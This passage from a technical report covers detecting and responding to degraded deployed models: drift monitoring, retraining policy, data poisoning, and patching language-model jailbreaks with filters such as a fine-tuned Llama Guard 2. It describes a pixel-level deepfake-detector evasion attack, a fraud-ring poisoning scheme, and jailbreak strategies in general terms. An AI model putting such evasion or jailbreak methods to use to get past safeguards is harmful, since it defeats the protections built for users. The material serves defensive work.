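CSIS reports much better results, with recognition at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Many of the people CSIS interviewed make or sell these systems. Different drones also carry different cameras, so the two accounts may not describe the same equipment. More importantly for judging reliability, each of these figures is a single value or range. Neither study tracks the accuracy of one unchanged model month by month, or measures how far accuracy fell when a new decoy appeared and how much retraining recovered. There is good evidence that target recognition needs frequent updates, but a commander can't use it to judge whether a three-month-old model is slightly worse or nearly useless.

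### Deepfake detectors and new generators

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that software has made or altered to show something that never happened. Detectors are usually classifiers trained on real and fake examples, and they often rely on traces left by particular generators. When a new generator leaves different traces, a detector can miss its output even if nobody tried to evade detection.

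In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, collected from social media and from users of a detection service. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its score is close to guessing. Commercial detectors and models that the researchers trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

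This compares two kinds of test, so it has the same problem as the Excalibur figures. The 2024 files came from newer generators, but they also covered 52 languages and came from 88 websites, many of which compress or resize uploads. People also tend to submit files they already find suspicious. Age alone can't explain the whole drop. Results on fakes from 2024 also don't show how well current detectors handle the generators of late 2026.

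Deliberate evasion can do even more damage, even when the generators stay the same. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked an image detector that had an AUC of 0.95 across many generators. With full access to the detector, they changed only the lowest bit of each pixel, which a viewer wouldn't notice. The AUC fell to 0.0005, meaning the detector ranked almost every fake as more genuine than the real images. An attack without access to the detector lowered the AUC to 0.22.

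A team can often separate the two causes by making its own fakes. Suppose a detector used to catch 90% of fakes and now catches 50% of those in circulation, most of which come from one new generator. The team uses that generator to make several hundred images of similar subjects, then compresses them the way social media sites do. If the detector catches about 50% of these too, the new generator is enough to explain the decline, and examples from it are the obvious training data to add. If the detector catches 85%, most of the decline comes from something else people are doing to the circulating files. That could be deliberate evasion or an innocent step such as applying a popular photo filter, so the team has to examine the missed files to tell which.

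## Noticing that a deployed model has become unreliable

The deepfake team in that example knows its detector is missing more fakes. Many teams wouldn't know, because an unreliable model usually keeps returning answers in the normal format without warning. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call this a "silent failure".

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with those at high risk. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that a routine checkup of the model revealed that during the COVID-19 pandemic it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

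Staff could have been monitoring the model and still missed its decline. According to *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the model became substantially worse at identifying high-risk patients, but two common measures barely fell, namely calibration (how well predicted risks match actual death rates) and discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk). A prompt appears only when a patient's score crosses a threshold, so a model can rank patients about as well as before and still miss more of those who will die. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar problem in predicting deaths after surgery. For some models, AUC hardly changed while the trade-off between precision and recall became drastically worse. The bank should therefore track the share of fraud it catches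 at its current threshold, because its decisions depend on that figure.

### Labelled outcomes

The best evidence that a model is failing comes from comparing its predictions with the correct answers, or labels. Labels can be easy to collect, since cardholders report fraud anyway, but they arrive late. A bank may wait weeks for them, and for some models the delay is much longer. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates whether a US veteran will die or go to hospital within 90 days. Nobody can fully check its scores until those 90 days have passed.

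Recorded outcomes are also incomplete. If a cardholder never notices a fraudulent payment, the bank records it as honest. If the bank blocks an honest payment and the customer uses another card, the bank may never learn of its mistake.

Even complete outcome data can be misread. Among veterans whom the model rated as high-risk, the share who died or went to hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this decline produced 18,288 extra false positives. But the high-risk group was always the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, while the share of all veterans who died or went to hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the model had still flagged the same proportion of veterans who had these outcomes, and the same proportion of those who did not, as in 2016, the share in the high-risk group would have fallen to about 15% anyway,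 so most of the decline came from the outcomes becoming rarer.

### Audited samples

A team that can't wait for outcomes can pay people to label a sample of recent cases. The labels may arrive within a day, but they take skilled work. Scientific American reports that Stanford needed 115 hours of labour over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the size of the failure. Suppose the bank's investigators check randomly chosen payments from one risky category, and the detector normally gets 5% of them wrong. The bank wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detects a real rise 80% of the time. If *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ is the higher one, the bank needs roughly this many labelled cases:

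*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise to 8%, the bank needs about 380 cases. It would expect 19 errors among them if nothing had changed and about 30 if the error rate had risen, so it would raise the alarm at around 26.

The formula is too rough for a rise to 50%, but by exact calculation, five cases are enough. If the bank raises the alarm at two or more errors, it will detect the rise 81% of the time and raise a false alarm 2% of the time.

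At 20 labels a day, the small rise takes 19 days to detect and the large one takes less than a day. If the labels arrive 90 days late, detection takes 109 days and about 90 days, respectively. A bank that waits for outcomes will therefore miss even an abrupt failure for months, although it could easily see the failure if someone were labelling current cases.

Random audits can still miss rare problems. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 20 payments a day from the whole bank will include a fraud about once every 50 days. The bank therefore has to sample by category, with extra checks where the number of payments is growing quickly. Investigators also have to contact the cardholder, because a $30 pharmacy purchase made with a stolen card can look ordinary in the payment record.

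### CUSUM, a running test for errors

If the bank waits for all 380 labels before running the test, it could take 19 days to react to a failure that was obvious on the first day. Repeating the test every day instead raises the false alarm rate above the planned 5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids both problems by keeping a running total of unexpected errors.

With 20 labels a day and a 5% error rate, the bank expects one error a day, with a standard deviation of about one. It can then run the test as follows:

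1. **Choose an allowance, *K*.** This is usually half the increase worth detecting. To detect a rise from one error a day to two, *K* is 0.5.
2. **Update the total, *S*, each day.** Add the day's errors, then subtract the expected number and the allowance. If the result is negative, set it to zero:

   *S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + errors − 1 − *K*)

3. **Raise the alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *H*.** A common choice is four standard deviations, which is about 4 here.

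| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *S* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes on day 8. No single day's errors would have justified it, because three or more errors occur by chance about one day in thirteen. If the error rate jumped to 50%, the bank would expect ten errors on the first day, which would raise *S* from 0 to 8.5.

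Raising *H* or *K* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, using simulations in which a model's average performance score dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations of its daily variation. The bank's rise from 5% to 8% is also about 0.6 standard deviations.

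| *H* (standard deviations) | *K* (standard deviations) | Average detection delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1.0 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1.0 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The long delays are partly due to the choice of *K*. Half of this drop is 0.3, but the simulations set *K* to at least 0.6, the size of the whole drop. At 0.6, the total grows after the drop only by chance, and at 1.0 it tends to shrink.

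Larger changes are much easier to detect. When the researchers applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms, the share of cancer-free scans that a model correctly cleared changed by about 1.5 standard deviations. CUSUM detected this in about three days, with 285 days between false alarms. A follow-up, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), tracked the share of scans that the model called negative, which a hospital can count without labels. A change of the same relative size took five days to detect, with 293 days between false alarms. However, tracking this share can miss a failure if missed cancers and wrongly flagged healthy patients increase by the same number.

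False alarms waste investigators' time, and they do more harm if each one automatically resets the model. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested this on artificial data streams that each had one abrupt change. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and drift detector, and with lower error in only two. Fast detection mattered most when the change was severe.

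*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, an alternative to CUSUM for sequential testing. It checks whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes and is designed to limit false alarms during open-ended monitoring. Because it needs evidence to build up, it may detect a brief failure late or not at all. The paper suggests pairing it with a faster test that has weaker guarantees against false alarms.

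### Disagreement between models

A team without labels can compare its model with others trained for the same task. If the models agreed on 98% of last month's payments but only 85% of today's, at least one of them must be making more mistakes on today's. The comparison takes some extra computing, but it gives an answer immediately and works on commercial products whose internals are secret. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that compares a brain-bleed detector with five independent models and warns the radiologist when they disagree.

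*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that compares a model's usual answers with those of other versions of the same model. D3M learns a range of plausible settings for the model's last layer, samples many versions from that range, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the usual answers. It does this repeatedly on familiar data to learn how much disagreement is normal, then raises an alarm if disagreement on new data is unusually high.

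The researchers tested D3M on three changes known to make models worse, with all methods set to a false-alarm rate of about 10%. D3M detected the problem 99% of the time when given 50 tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, and 74% of the time when given 50 everyday photos from a newly collected test set. The five tests that compared inputs did no better than chance on the photos, with four raising alarms 4–5% of the time and the fifth 12%. On heart-disease records, D3M's detection rate was 69% and varied widely between runs, while one of the input tests reached 98%.

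D3M also produced few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly did.

Disagreement between models can't reveal mistakes they all share. If the bank's backup detector was trained on the same outdated payment data as the main one, both would approve the fraud ring's purchases, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the purchases were legitimate.

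### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. A fall in average confidence may be an early sign of trouble, but a model can also be confidently wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) shows that simple consistency rules can find such errors. One rule raises an alert when an object in a video rapidly changes from one category to another. The bank could likewise check for near-identical payments that receive very different risk scores, though such rules catch only the kinds of mistake that someone anticipated.

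Other methods estimate how unusual an input is for the class that the model has assigned it. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, built one called Transcendent for malware detectors:

1. It gives each known app a strangeness score. For a detector like Drebin, this can be based on how close the app lies to the decision boundary.
2. When Drebin labels a new app as harmless, say, Transcendent calculates the share of known harmless apps that are at least as strange. If only 2 in 1,000 are, this share is 0.002.
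3. If the share is below a threshold set for that class, Transcendent rejects Drebin's answer and sends the app to a human analyst.

The researchers trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its average F1 score over time (AUT) was 0.48 without rejection and 0.95 on the apps that the best version of Transcendent accepted. Rejecting apps by Drebin's own probability estimates raised the score only to 0.53, so Transcendent's extra calculation was worthwhile.

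The 0.95 excludes the rejected apps, which analysts still have to label. Transcendent rejected about 26 a day, well below the 80 a day that a team could handle according to an earlier study's estimate. But the dataset contained only about 140 apps a day. At the same rejection rate, an app store that received 10,000 a day would have to examine nearly 1,900.

For two other versions of Transcendent, the F1 score on rejected apps was zero. This shows that Drebin would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that Drebin would have misclassified every rejected app, but F1 does not count harmless apps that are correctly passed. Some of those rejections may therefore have been unnecessary.

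A rising rejection rate is also an unreliable guide to how much accuracy will fall. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) compared it with a signal of their own. They trained a new decision tree every two months, turned each tree into if-then rules, and measured how much the importance of each feature had changed. They then checked how closely this measure followed the change in accuracy in the next period.

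When the trees had to tell one malware family from another, the new signal's correlation averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across the six family pairings. The averages for the rejection rates of two versions of Transcendent were 0.23 and −0.08, though Transcendent did better on some pairings. Results were worse when the trees had to tell malware from harmless files, which is closer to the bank's task. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so the same reading could precede either a rise or a fall in accuracy. The method also can't replace labels, because it needs them to train each new tree.

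### Changes in the inputs

Input monitoring needs neither labels nor a second model, and it can give a result the same day. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares one feature at a time. For payment amounts, it works like this:

1. Keep a reference sample of *n* payments from the training period and collect *m* payments from today.
2. For every possible amount, calculate the share of payments in each sample that are no larger than it.
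3. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*n* × *m*)). If nothing has changed, this happens about 5% of the time.

With 10,000 reference payments and 500 from today, the limit is 0.062. If 62% of the reference payments and 70% of today's are for $40 or less, the gap is at least 0.08 and the alarm goes off.

That alarm could easily have a harmless cause, such as a sale at a popular shop. Large samples make this problem worse. With a million payments in each sample, the limit is about 0.002, so a shift of a quarter of a percentage point is enough to raise an alarm. Monitoring many features adds false alarms. If the bank tests 14 independent features at the 5% level, at least one will raise an alarm on about half the days when nothing has changed. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features, reduces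 this to about one day in twenty but makes real changes harder to detect.

Small samples can cause just as much trouble for other tests. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that didn't change. One test, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. With 50 cases, each bin holds only about five, so chance alone typically pushes the PSI of each feature close to the usual alarm level of 0.2. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised false alarms, but it also missed almost all the real changes Singh introduced.

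Even with better settings, input tests don't measure whether the model's answers are right. Vela and colleagues' finding that the same data can cause one model to fail but not another also suggests this limitation. In the veterans' study, 19 inputs changed markedly, mostly during the pandemic, but when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline, its performance declined just as much.

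Input tests also miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks identical to harmless apps in every feature the detector uses.

An opponent can come close to this on purpose. As the earlier example showed, when 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, thieves can replace all their methods and move the overall distribution by only 0.001 in total variation. That is half the KS test's alarm limit, even with a million payments in each sample. Testing each type of merchant separately would make the thieves easier to spot, but they could respond by spreading their payments across more types.

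Input alarms still help decide which cases to label first. If the number of small pharmacy payments jumps, investigators can check a handful that afternoon, and five labels are usually enough to reveal a failure as large as a rise from 5% to 50%. The bank should keep some of its daily labels for randomly chosen payments within each category, because a skilled opponent may avoid triggering any alarm that doesn't use labels.

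## Deciding when to retrain

Once the bank can measure how well its detector is working, it has to decide how often to replace it. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out that computing time is only part of the cost. People also have to collect and clean the new data and deploy the new model, which may have faults of its own.

The bank has three main options:

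| Approach | What it needs | Decline it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A rough estimate of how fast losses grow | Steady and gradual | A sudden failure lasts at least until the next date |
| Retraining on an alarm | Recent labels or another reliable signal, and staff ready to act | Rare and abrupt | A slow decline can go unnoticed, and false alarms cost money |
| Continuous updating | A constant supply of quick, trustworthy labels | Fast but gradual | Bad data can reach the live model before anyone looks at it |

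Amazon's FraudFox system updates continuously. Building each update on the last can work better than returning to the original model each time. *HYDRA* (2026) reports higher F1 scores for an Android malware detector that kept learning from month to month than for one that returned to its original parameters before each monthly update.

### The best interval for a steady decline

Suppose each retraining costs *C*, and the losses caused by the detector's age grow by *a* dollars each day. If the bank retrains every *T* days, these losses add up to about *aT*²/2 between retrainings. The average cost is therefore:

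cost per day = *C*/*T* + *aT*/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of retraining over more days but gives the losses longer to grow. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *a*/2, equals zero:

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*)

If *C* is $20,000 and *a* is $100, the best interval is 20 days. The bank then pays $1,000 a day for retraining and loses another $1,000 a day to ageing.

The bank's estimate of *a* doesn't have to be precise. It would have to be off by a factor of four to make the bank retrain every 10 days or every 40 days, and either schedule would cost $2,500 a day, only 25% more than the best one. But the estimate should count only losses that retraining would remove, which the bank can estimate from a temporal drift matrix.

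Late labels add a cost that no retraining schedule can remove. If labels take *L* days to arrive, each new detector is already *L* days out of date when the bank deploys it, which adds *aL* to the daily cost. With a six-week delay, that is $4,200 a day, more than twice the $2,000 a day that retraining and ageing cost together. Paying investigators to label recent payments could save more than any change to the schedule.

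The formula also gives a rule that doesn't require knowing *a* in advance. After 20 days, the accumulated losses equal the $20,000 cost of retraining, so the bank can keep a running total of its extra losses and retrain when the total reaches *C*. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents an algorithm that weighs these two costs against each other, and one version uses a cumulative total.

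Waiting until a single day's losses exceed *C* would be a mistake. For the bank, that would take 200 days and cost an average of $10,100 a day.

### Sudden failures between scheduled dates

Suppose the detector also fails abruptly at random times, and each failure costs $20,000 a day. If the bank retrains only every 20 days, a failure lasts 10 days on average and costs $200,000. If the bank detects and repairs the failure in 3 days, it costs $60,000 plus $20,000 for the extra retraining.

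The 10-day average is optimistic. If a failure starts the day before a scheduled retraining, the bank will have almost no labelled examples of it, and the new detector may repeat the mistake for another 20 days. A fraud ring that knows the schedule can also attack just after a retraining and continue for nearly 20 days until the next one, costing the bank about $400,000.

Retraining more often helps, but less than a good alarm does. If a failure happens once every 200 days on average, its expected cost has the same effect on the formula as raising the daily growth in losses by $100. The best retraining interval falls to 14 days, and the total cost is about $2,830 a day. Keeping the 20-day schedule and adding the three-day alarm costs $2,400 a day.

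That advantage of $430 a day would disappear if false alarms triggered a full retraining every 47 days. The bank should therefore have investigators check a few cases before it retrains.

### What comparisons of retraining policies have found

When the data barely changes, the best retraining interval can be very long. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of sales-forecasting model on 28,298 daily sales records from Walmart and 15,053 weekly ones from other retailers. For most of the models, training once and not retraining for a year raised the error by less than 5% compared with weekly retraining. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%. Zanotti attributes the small increase in error to stable demand, so the result is not evidence that models facing an opponent can go as long without retraining.

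A simulation in Katz's *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) supports using alarms for sudden changes. Katz keeps a second copy of the model that learns from every new batch of data, and retrains the deployed model when the gap between the two is unusually large for the model's age. Over 200 periods in which nothing changed, this rule triggered an average of 1.4 retrainings, compared with 8 for a CUSUM alarm and 47 for a fixed schedule.

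When the data did change, the rule's total cost averaged 39% less than the schedule's for abrupt shifts and 27% less for gradual drift. It was only 2% and 1% less than CUSUM's, so most of the benefit came from responding to evidence at all. However, the schedule may have been a weak baseline. In stable conditions, its total cost was about three times that of never retraining, which suggests that Katz's tuning process didn't suit those conditions.

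The problem with alarms is that they don't account for the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues tested this on Australian electricity price data. When the retraining cost was low, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average, and when it was high, the best schedule never retrained. ADWIN, a standard drift alarm, retrained about once in both cases. The researchers' method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible replacements, then compares their expected costs. It retrained 2.5 times when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. It had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets.

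Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison for malware in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They ran 400 experiments using 23,190 malicious Android apps dated from 2005 to 2020, and each model had to tell one malware family from another. They put one family's apps in date order and divided them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing, and kept the other family's apps the same throughout.

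Their best alarm learned what typical apps looked like and triggered retraining when the proportion of unusual ones changed enough. The results for a multilayer perceptron were:

| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% |
| Retraining on every batch | 96.7% |
| Retraining on an alarm | 94.9% |

The alarm required about 65% fewer retrainings than the periodic policy. But the study probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the researchers tuned each model on the same test apps they used to score it. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance. A model retrained on every batch had the advantage of this tuning every time, while the frozen model had it only on the first batch.

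The study also doesn't show that the alarm picked good moments to retrain. Retraining on every third batch would have saved about as much work, but the researchers didn't test that schedule. Such a schedule can do well. On a set of dated school portraits, *Modyn* (2023) found that retraining every three years instead of every year cut the number of retrainings from 75 to 26 and lowered accuracy only slightly.

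In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), Rahman and Tabassum compared retraining policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a penalty of 5 units to retraining and 1 to recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers.

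| Policy | Average AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retraining every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift and poor performance | 0.641 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. It used one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units, so the total of 12 may include the initial training. These costs are assumptions, and a lender that can retrain cheaply would have good reason to prefer yearly retraining for its higher AUC.

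Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered policy also had the smallest average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration. But with only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The researchers also chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years, which a lender couldn't have done in advance. During training, the models could also learn from defaults that hadn't happened yet.

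These studies give good evidence that retraining at every opportunity is often wasteful, but weaker evidence that retraining in response to an alarm works better than retraining on a well-chosen schedule when performance declines gradually.

### How much old data to keep

Each time the bank retrains, it has to decide how far back the training data should go. The detector will mistake chance patterns for real ones if it trains on too few payments, and it will learn habits that customers and thieves have since dropped if it trains on too many old payments.

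Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the standard theory of this trade-off. Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ, measured by total variation distance, from one example to the next. If the model trains on the newest *n* examples, its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The error from staleness grows in proportion to *n*Δ, because a longer window reaches further into the past. With a constant *k* that is larger for more flexible models, the limit on the total error is roughly:

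error = *k*/√*n* + *n*Δ

The derivative, −*k*/(2*n*^(3/2)) + Δ, is zero when:

*n* = (*k*/(2Δ))^(2/3)

The best *n* is therefore proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the error limit at that *n* is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If the data starts to drift eight times as fast, the bank should keep a quarter as many examples, and the error limit will still double. For example, if *k* = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the best window is about 6,300 examples, with an error limit of 1.9 percentage points. Using 50,000 examples would raise the limit to 5.4 points.

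Earlier methods required a known drift rate, Δ, which a bank rarely has. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window until the results from the larger and smaller samples differ by more than chance would explain. They proved that its error limit is within a constant factor of the best one possible with a known drift rate. In practice, the bank can train separate detectors on the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months of data and compare them on its newest labelled payments, kept out of training.

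The calculation assumes that drift is steady and affects all the data. After the June attack, old records of small pharmacy payments are misleading, but those of foreign payments and large purchases are still useful. If the bank discarded everything from before the attack, it would have only a few days of data. It would do better to remove, or give less weight to, only the old records of small pharmacy payments. A short window can also miss seasonal patterns, as it did for Vela and colleagues' weather models.

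### Choosing which cases to label

Labels are often the most expensive part of retraining. Active learning reduces this cost by having people label only the new cases that are likely to improve the model most. A common method picks the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Another, called BADGE, picks cases that are both uncertain and different from one another.

Minnei and colleagues compared these methods on 1.5 million Windows files. The table shows average F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. The detector scored 66.3 without retraining and 91.4 when it was retrained on labels for every new file.

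| Share of new files labelled each month | Random choice | Most uncertain | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2% | 81.4 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| 5% | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.3 |

With 10% of the labels, the better methods scored within about a point of labelling everything. With 1% or 2%, labelling the most uncertain files did much worse than labelling files at random. Retraining on very few labels can even make a detector worse. On Android apps, one detector's F1 was 80.0 without retraining and 78.5 after retraining with a random 1% labelled.

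A cheaper option is to use the model's own confident answers as labels, known as pseudo-labels. On the Windows files, this reduced F1 from 66.3 to about 60 when the detector labelled 10% of the new files itself, and to 56 when it labelled 80%, because it was learning from its own mistakes. Pseudo-labels did help when people had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files. *ADAPT* (2025) is more positive, saying that pseudo-labelling can delay the effects of drift, but it also concludes that human labels may eventually become necessary.

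Choosing features that change slowly can reduce the need for new labels. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) combined a conventional Windows malware detector, a language model, and rules the language model wrote about what malware does when it runs. Over a year, the conventional detector averaged an F1 of 0.966 without retraining and 0.978 with monthly retraining on 1% of new labels. Trident averaged 0.982 without retraining. However, it has to run each file in an isolated environment, which can take five minutes or more, and some malware hides its behaviour there.

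The language model's training data may also have included information about these files, which dated from 2019 and 2020. As a check, the researchers wrote new rules from 2026 malware, and these caught 93.9% of other samples from that year. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't test how well the rules would work on later malware.

A search for uncertain cases would have missed the ring's $30 pharmacy payments, because the detector gave them low risk scores. The bank should therefore also train on some of the randomly chosen payments that it labels for monitoring. It still needs random payments to measure its error rate, because the uncertain cases are unusually hard and would make the error rate look too high.

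### When an opponent supplies the training data

Retraining lets opponents change the model as well as evade it. In a poisoning attack, they add misleading examples to the data the model will learn from.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 recent payments of a certain kind, of which 300 are fraudulent, and it blocks payments with more than a 20% chance of fraud. A fraud ring then makes another 1,000 similar payments from accounts it controls and never disputes them, so the bank records them as honest. The apparent fraud rate falls from 30% to 15%, and the retrained detector may start to let payments of this kind through. At $30 each, the ring's payments cost $30,000, but it gets most of that back if it also controls the merchant.

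Malware authors could similarly submit files designed to mislead future detectors to public scanning services, because researchers take training files from them. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware authors often submit early versions of their malware to these services and revise it until no detector flags it.

Pseudo-labels can cause the same damage without a deliberate attack, because every fraud that the detector confidently approves becomes a training example labeled "honest". Continuous updating makes this worse because these examples can affect the next decision before anyone has checked them.

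One defence is to wait until cardholders have had time to dispute a payment before treating it as legitimate. But holding back all new data for six weeks costs the bank the $4,200 a day calculated earlier. The bank can reduce that cost by training on confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only the data on unchecked payments. It must then correct for the unusually high share of fraud in the newest data, or the detector will block too many legitimate payments.

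The bank can also limit how many training examples come from any one merchant or group of linked accounts. Before replacing the detector, it should repeat its adaptive tests and compare the old and new versions on payments that investigators have verified and the bank has kept out of the training data.

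## Patching a model against a newly discovered attack

A few days of data on the June attack may not be enough to retrain the bank's whole detector, so the bank can start with a patch, a narrow fix for one known failure. For example, it could send every $30 pharmacy payment to an investigator. That would stop the current trick within hours, but it would delay honest customers' payments, and the ring could switch to $28 payments at pet shops.

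Developers of language models face the same problem with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce answers its safeguards are meant to block, such as help with making a weapon. Developers usually train the model to refuse such requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, that check requests and answers. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, while a narrow one produces only a specific kind of answer.

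A team that learns of a new jailbreak can patch it as follows:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the attack many times on the deployed version and record how often it works, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.
2. **Generate variants.** Apply the same trick to other harmful requests and change the wording. Set some variants aside for testing.
3. **Train or adjust a filter.** Use the remaining variants together with plenty of harmless requests.
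4. **Test the patch.** Try the variants that were set aside, and harmless requests that resemble the attack.
5. **Deploy it,** starting with a small share of users.
6. **Watch for the next version.** Keep the old attacks and rerun them after every update.

The fourth step needs far more harmless requests than attacks. If none of 300 attacks gets through, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attacks would. But if the filter wrongly refuses 1 harmless request in 2,000, a test with 300 harmless requests will probably show no refusals. With 40,000 harmless requests, the team would expect 20 wrong refusals at that rate and 40 if the patch had doubled the rate.

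### Patching from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of patching jailbreaks from a handful of examples as an alternative to searching for a perfect defence, because attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release.

The benchmark uses six known jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the researchers built three sets of attacks from separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The defence learned from examples in the first set. The second set tested it against the same strategy with new requests, and the third tested it against a variant it hadn't seen, such as the same kind of disguise with a different code.

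Peng and colleagues protected three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each request before the main model answers it. They gave the defence as few as one successful attack per strategy. In a step the researchers call proliferation, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests.

Guard fine-tuning, which trains Llama Guard 2 further on the imitations and on harmless requests, worked best of the five methods tested for using the imitations. With one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Another method had a language model write text patterns that matched the attacks. It reduced the success rate by more than 93% on the same strategies, but lost much more of its effectiveness on the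 variants than guard fine-tuning did.

When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on only the original examples, repeated many times, 12% of attacks across the two test sets succeeded. When they used the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did.

All five methods also made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues describe the increase as acceptable overall and minimal for guard fine-tuning. The true increase could be larger, because they trained the guard on WildChat requests and set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. Automated tools had also filtered inappropriate messages out of WildChat, so the test probably contained few harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones a new patch is most likely to block.

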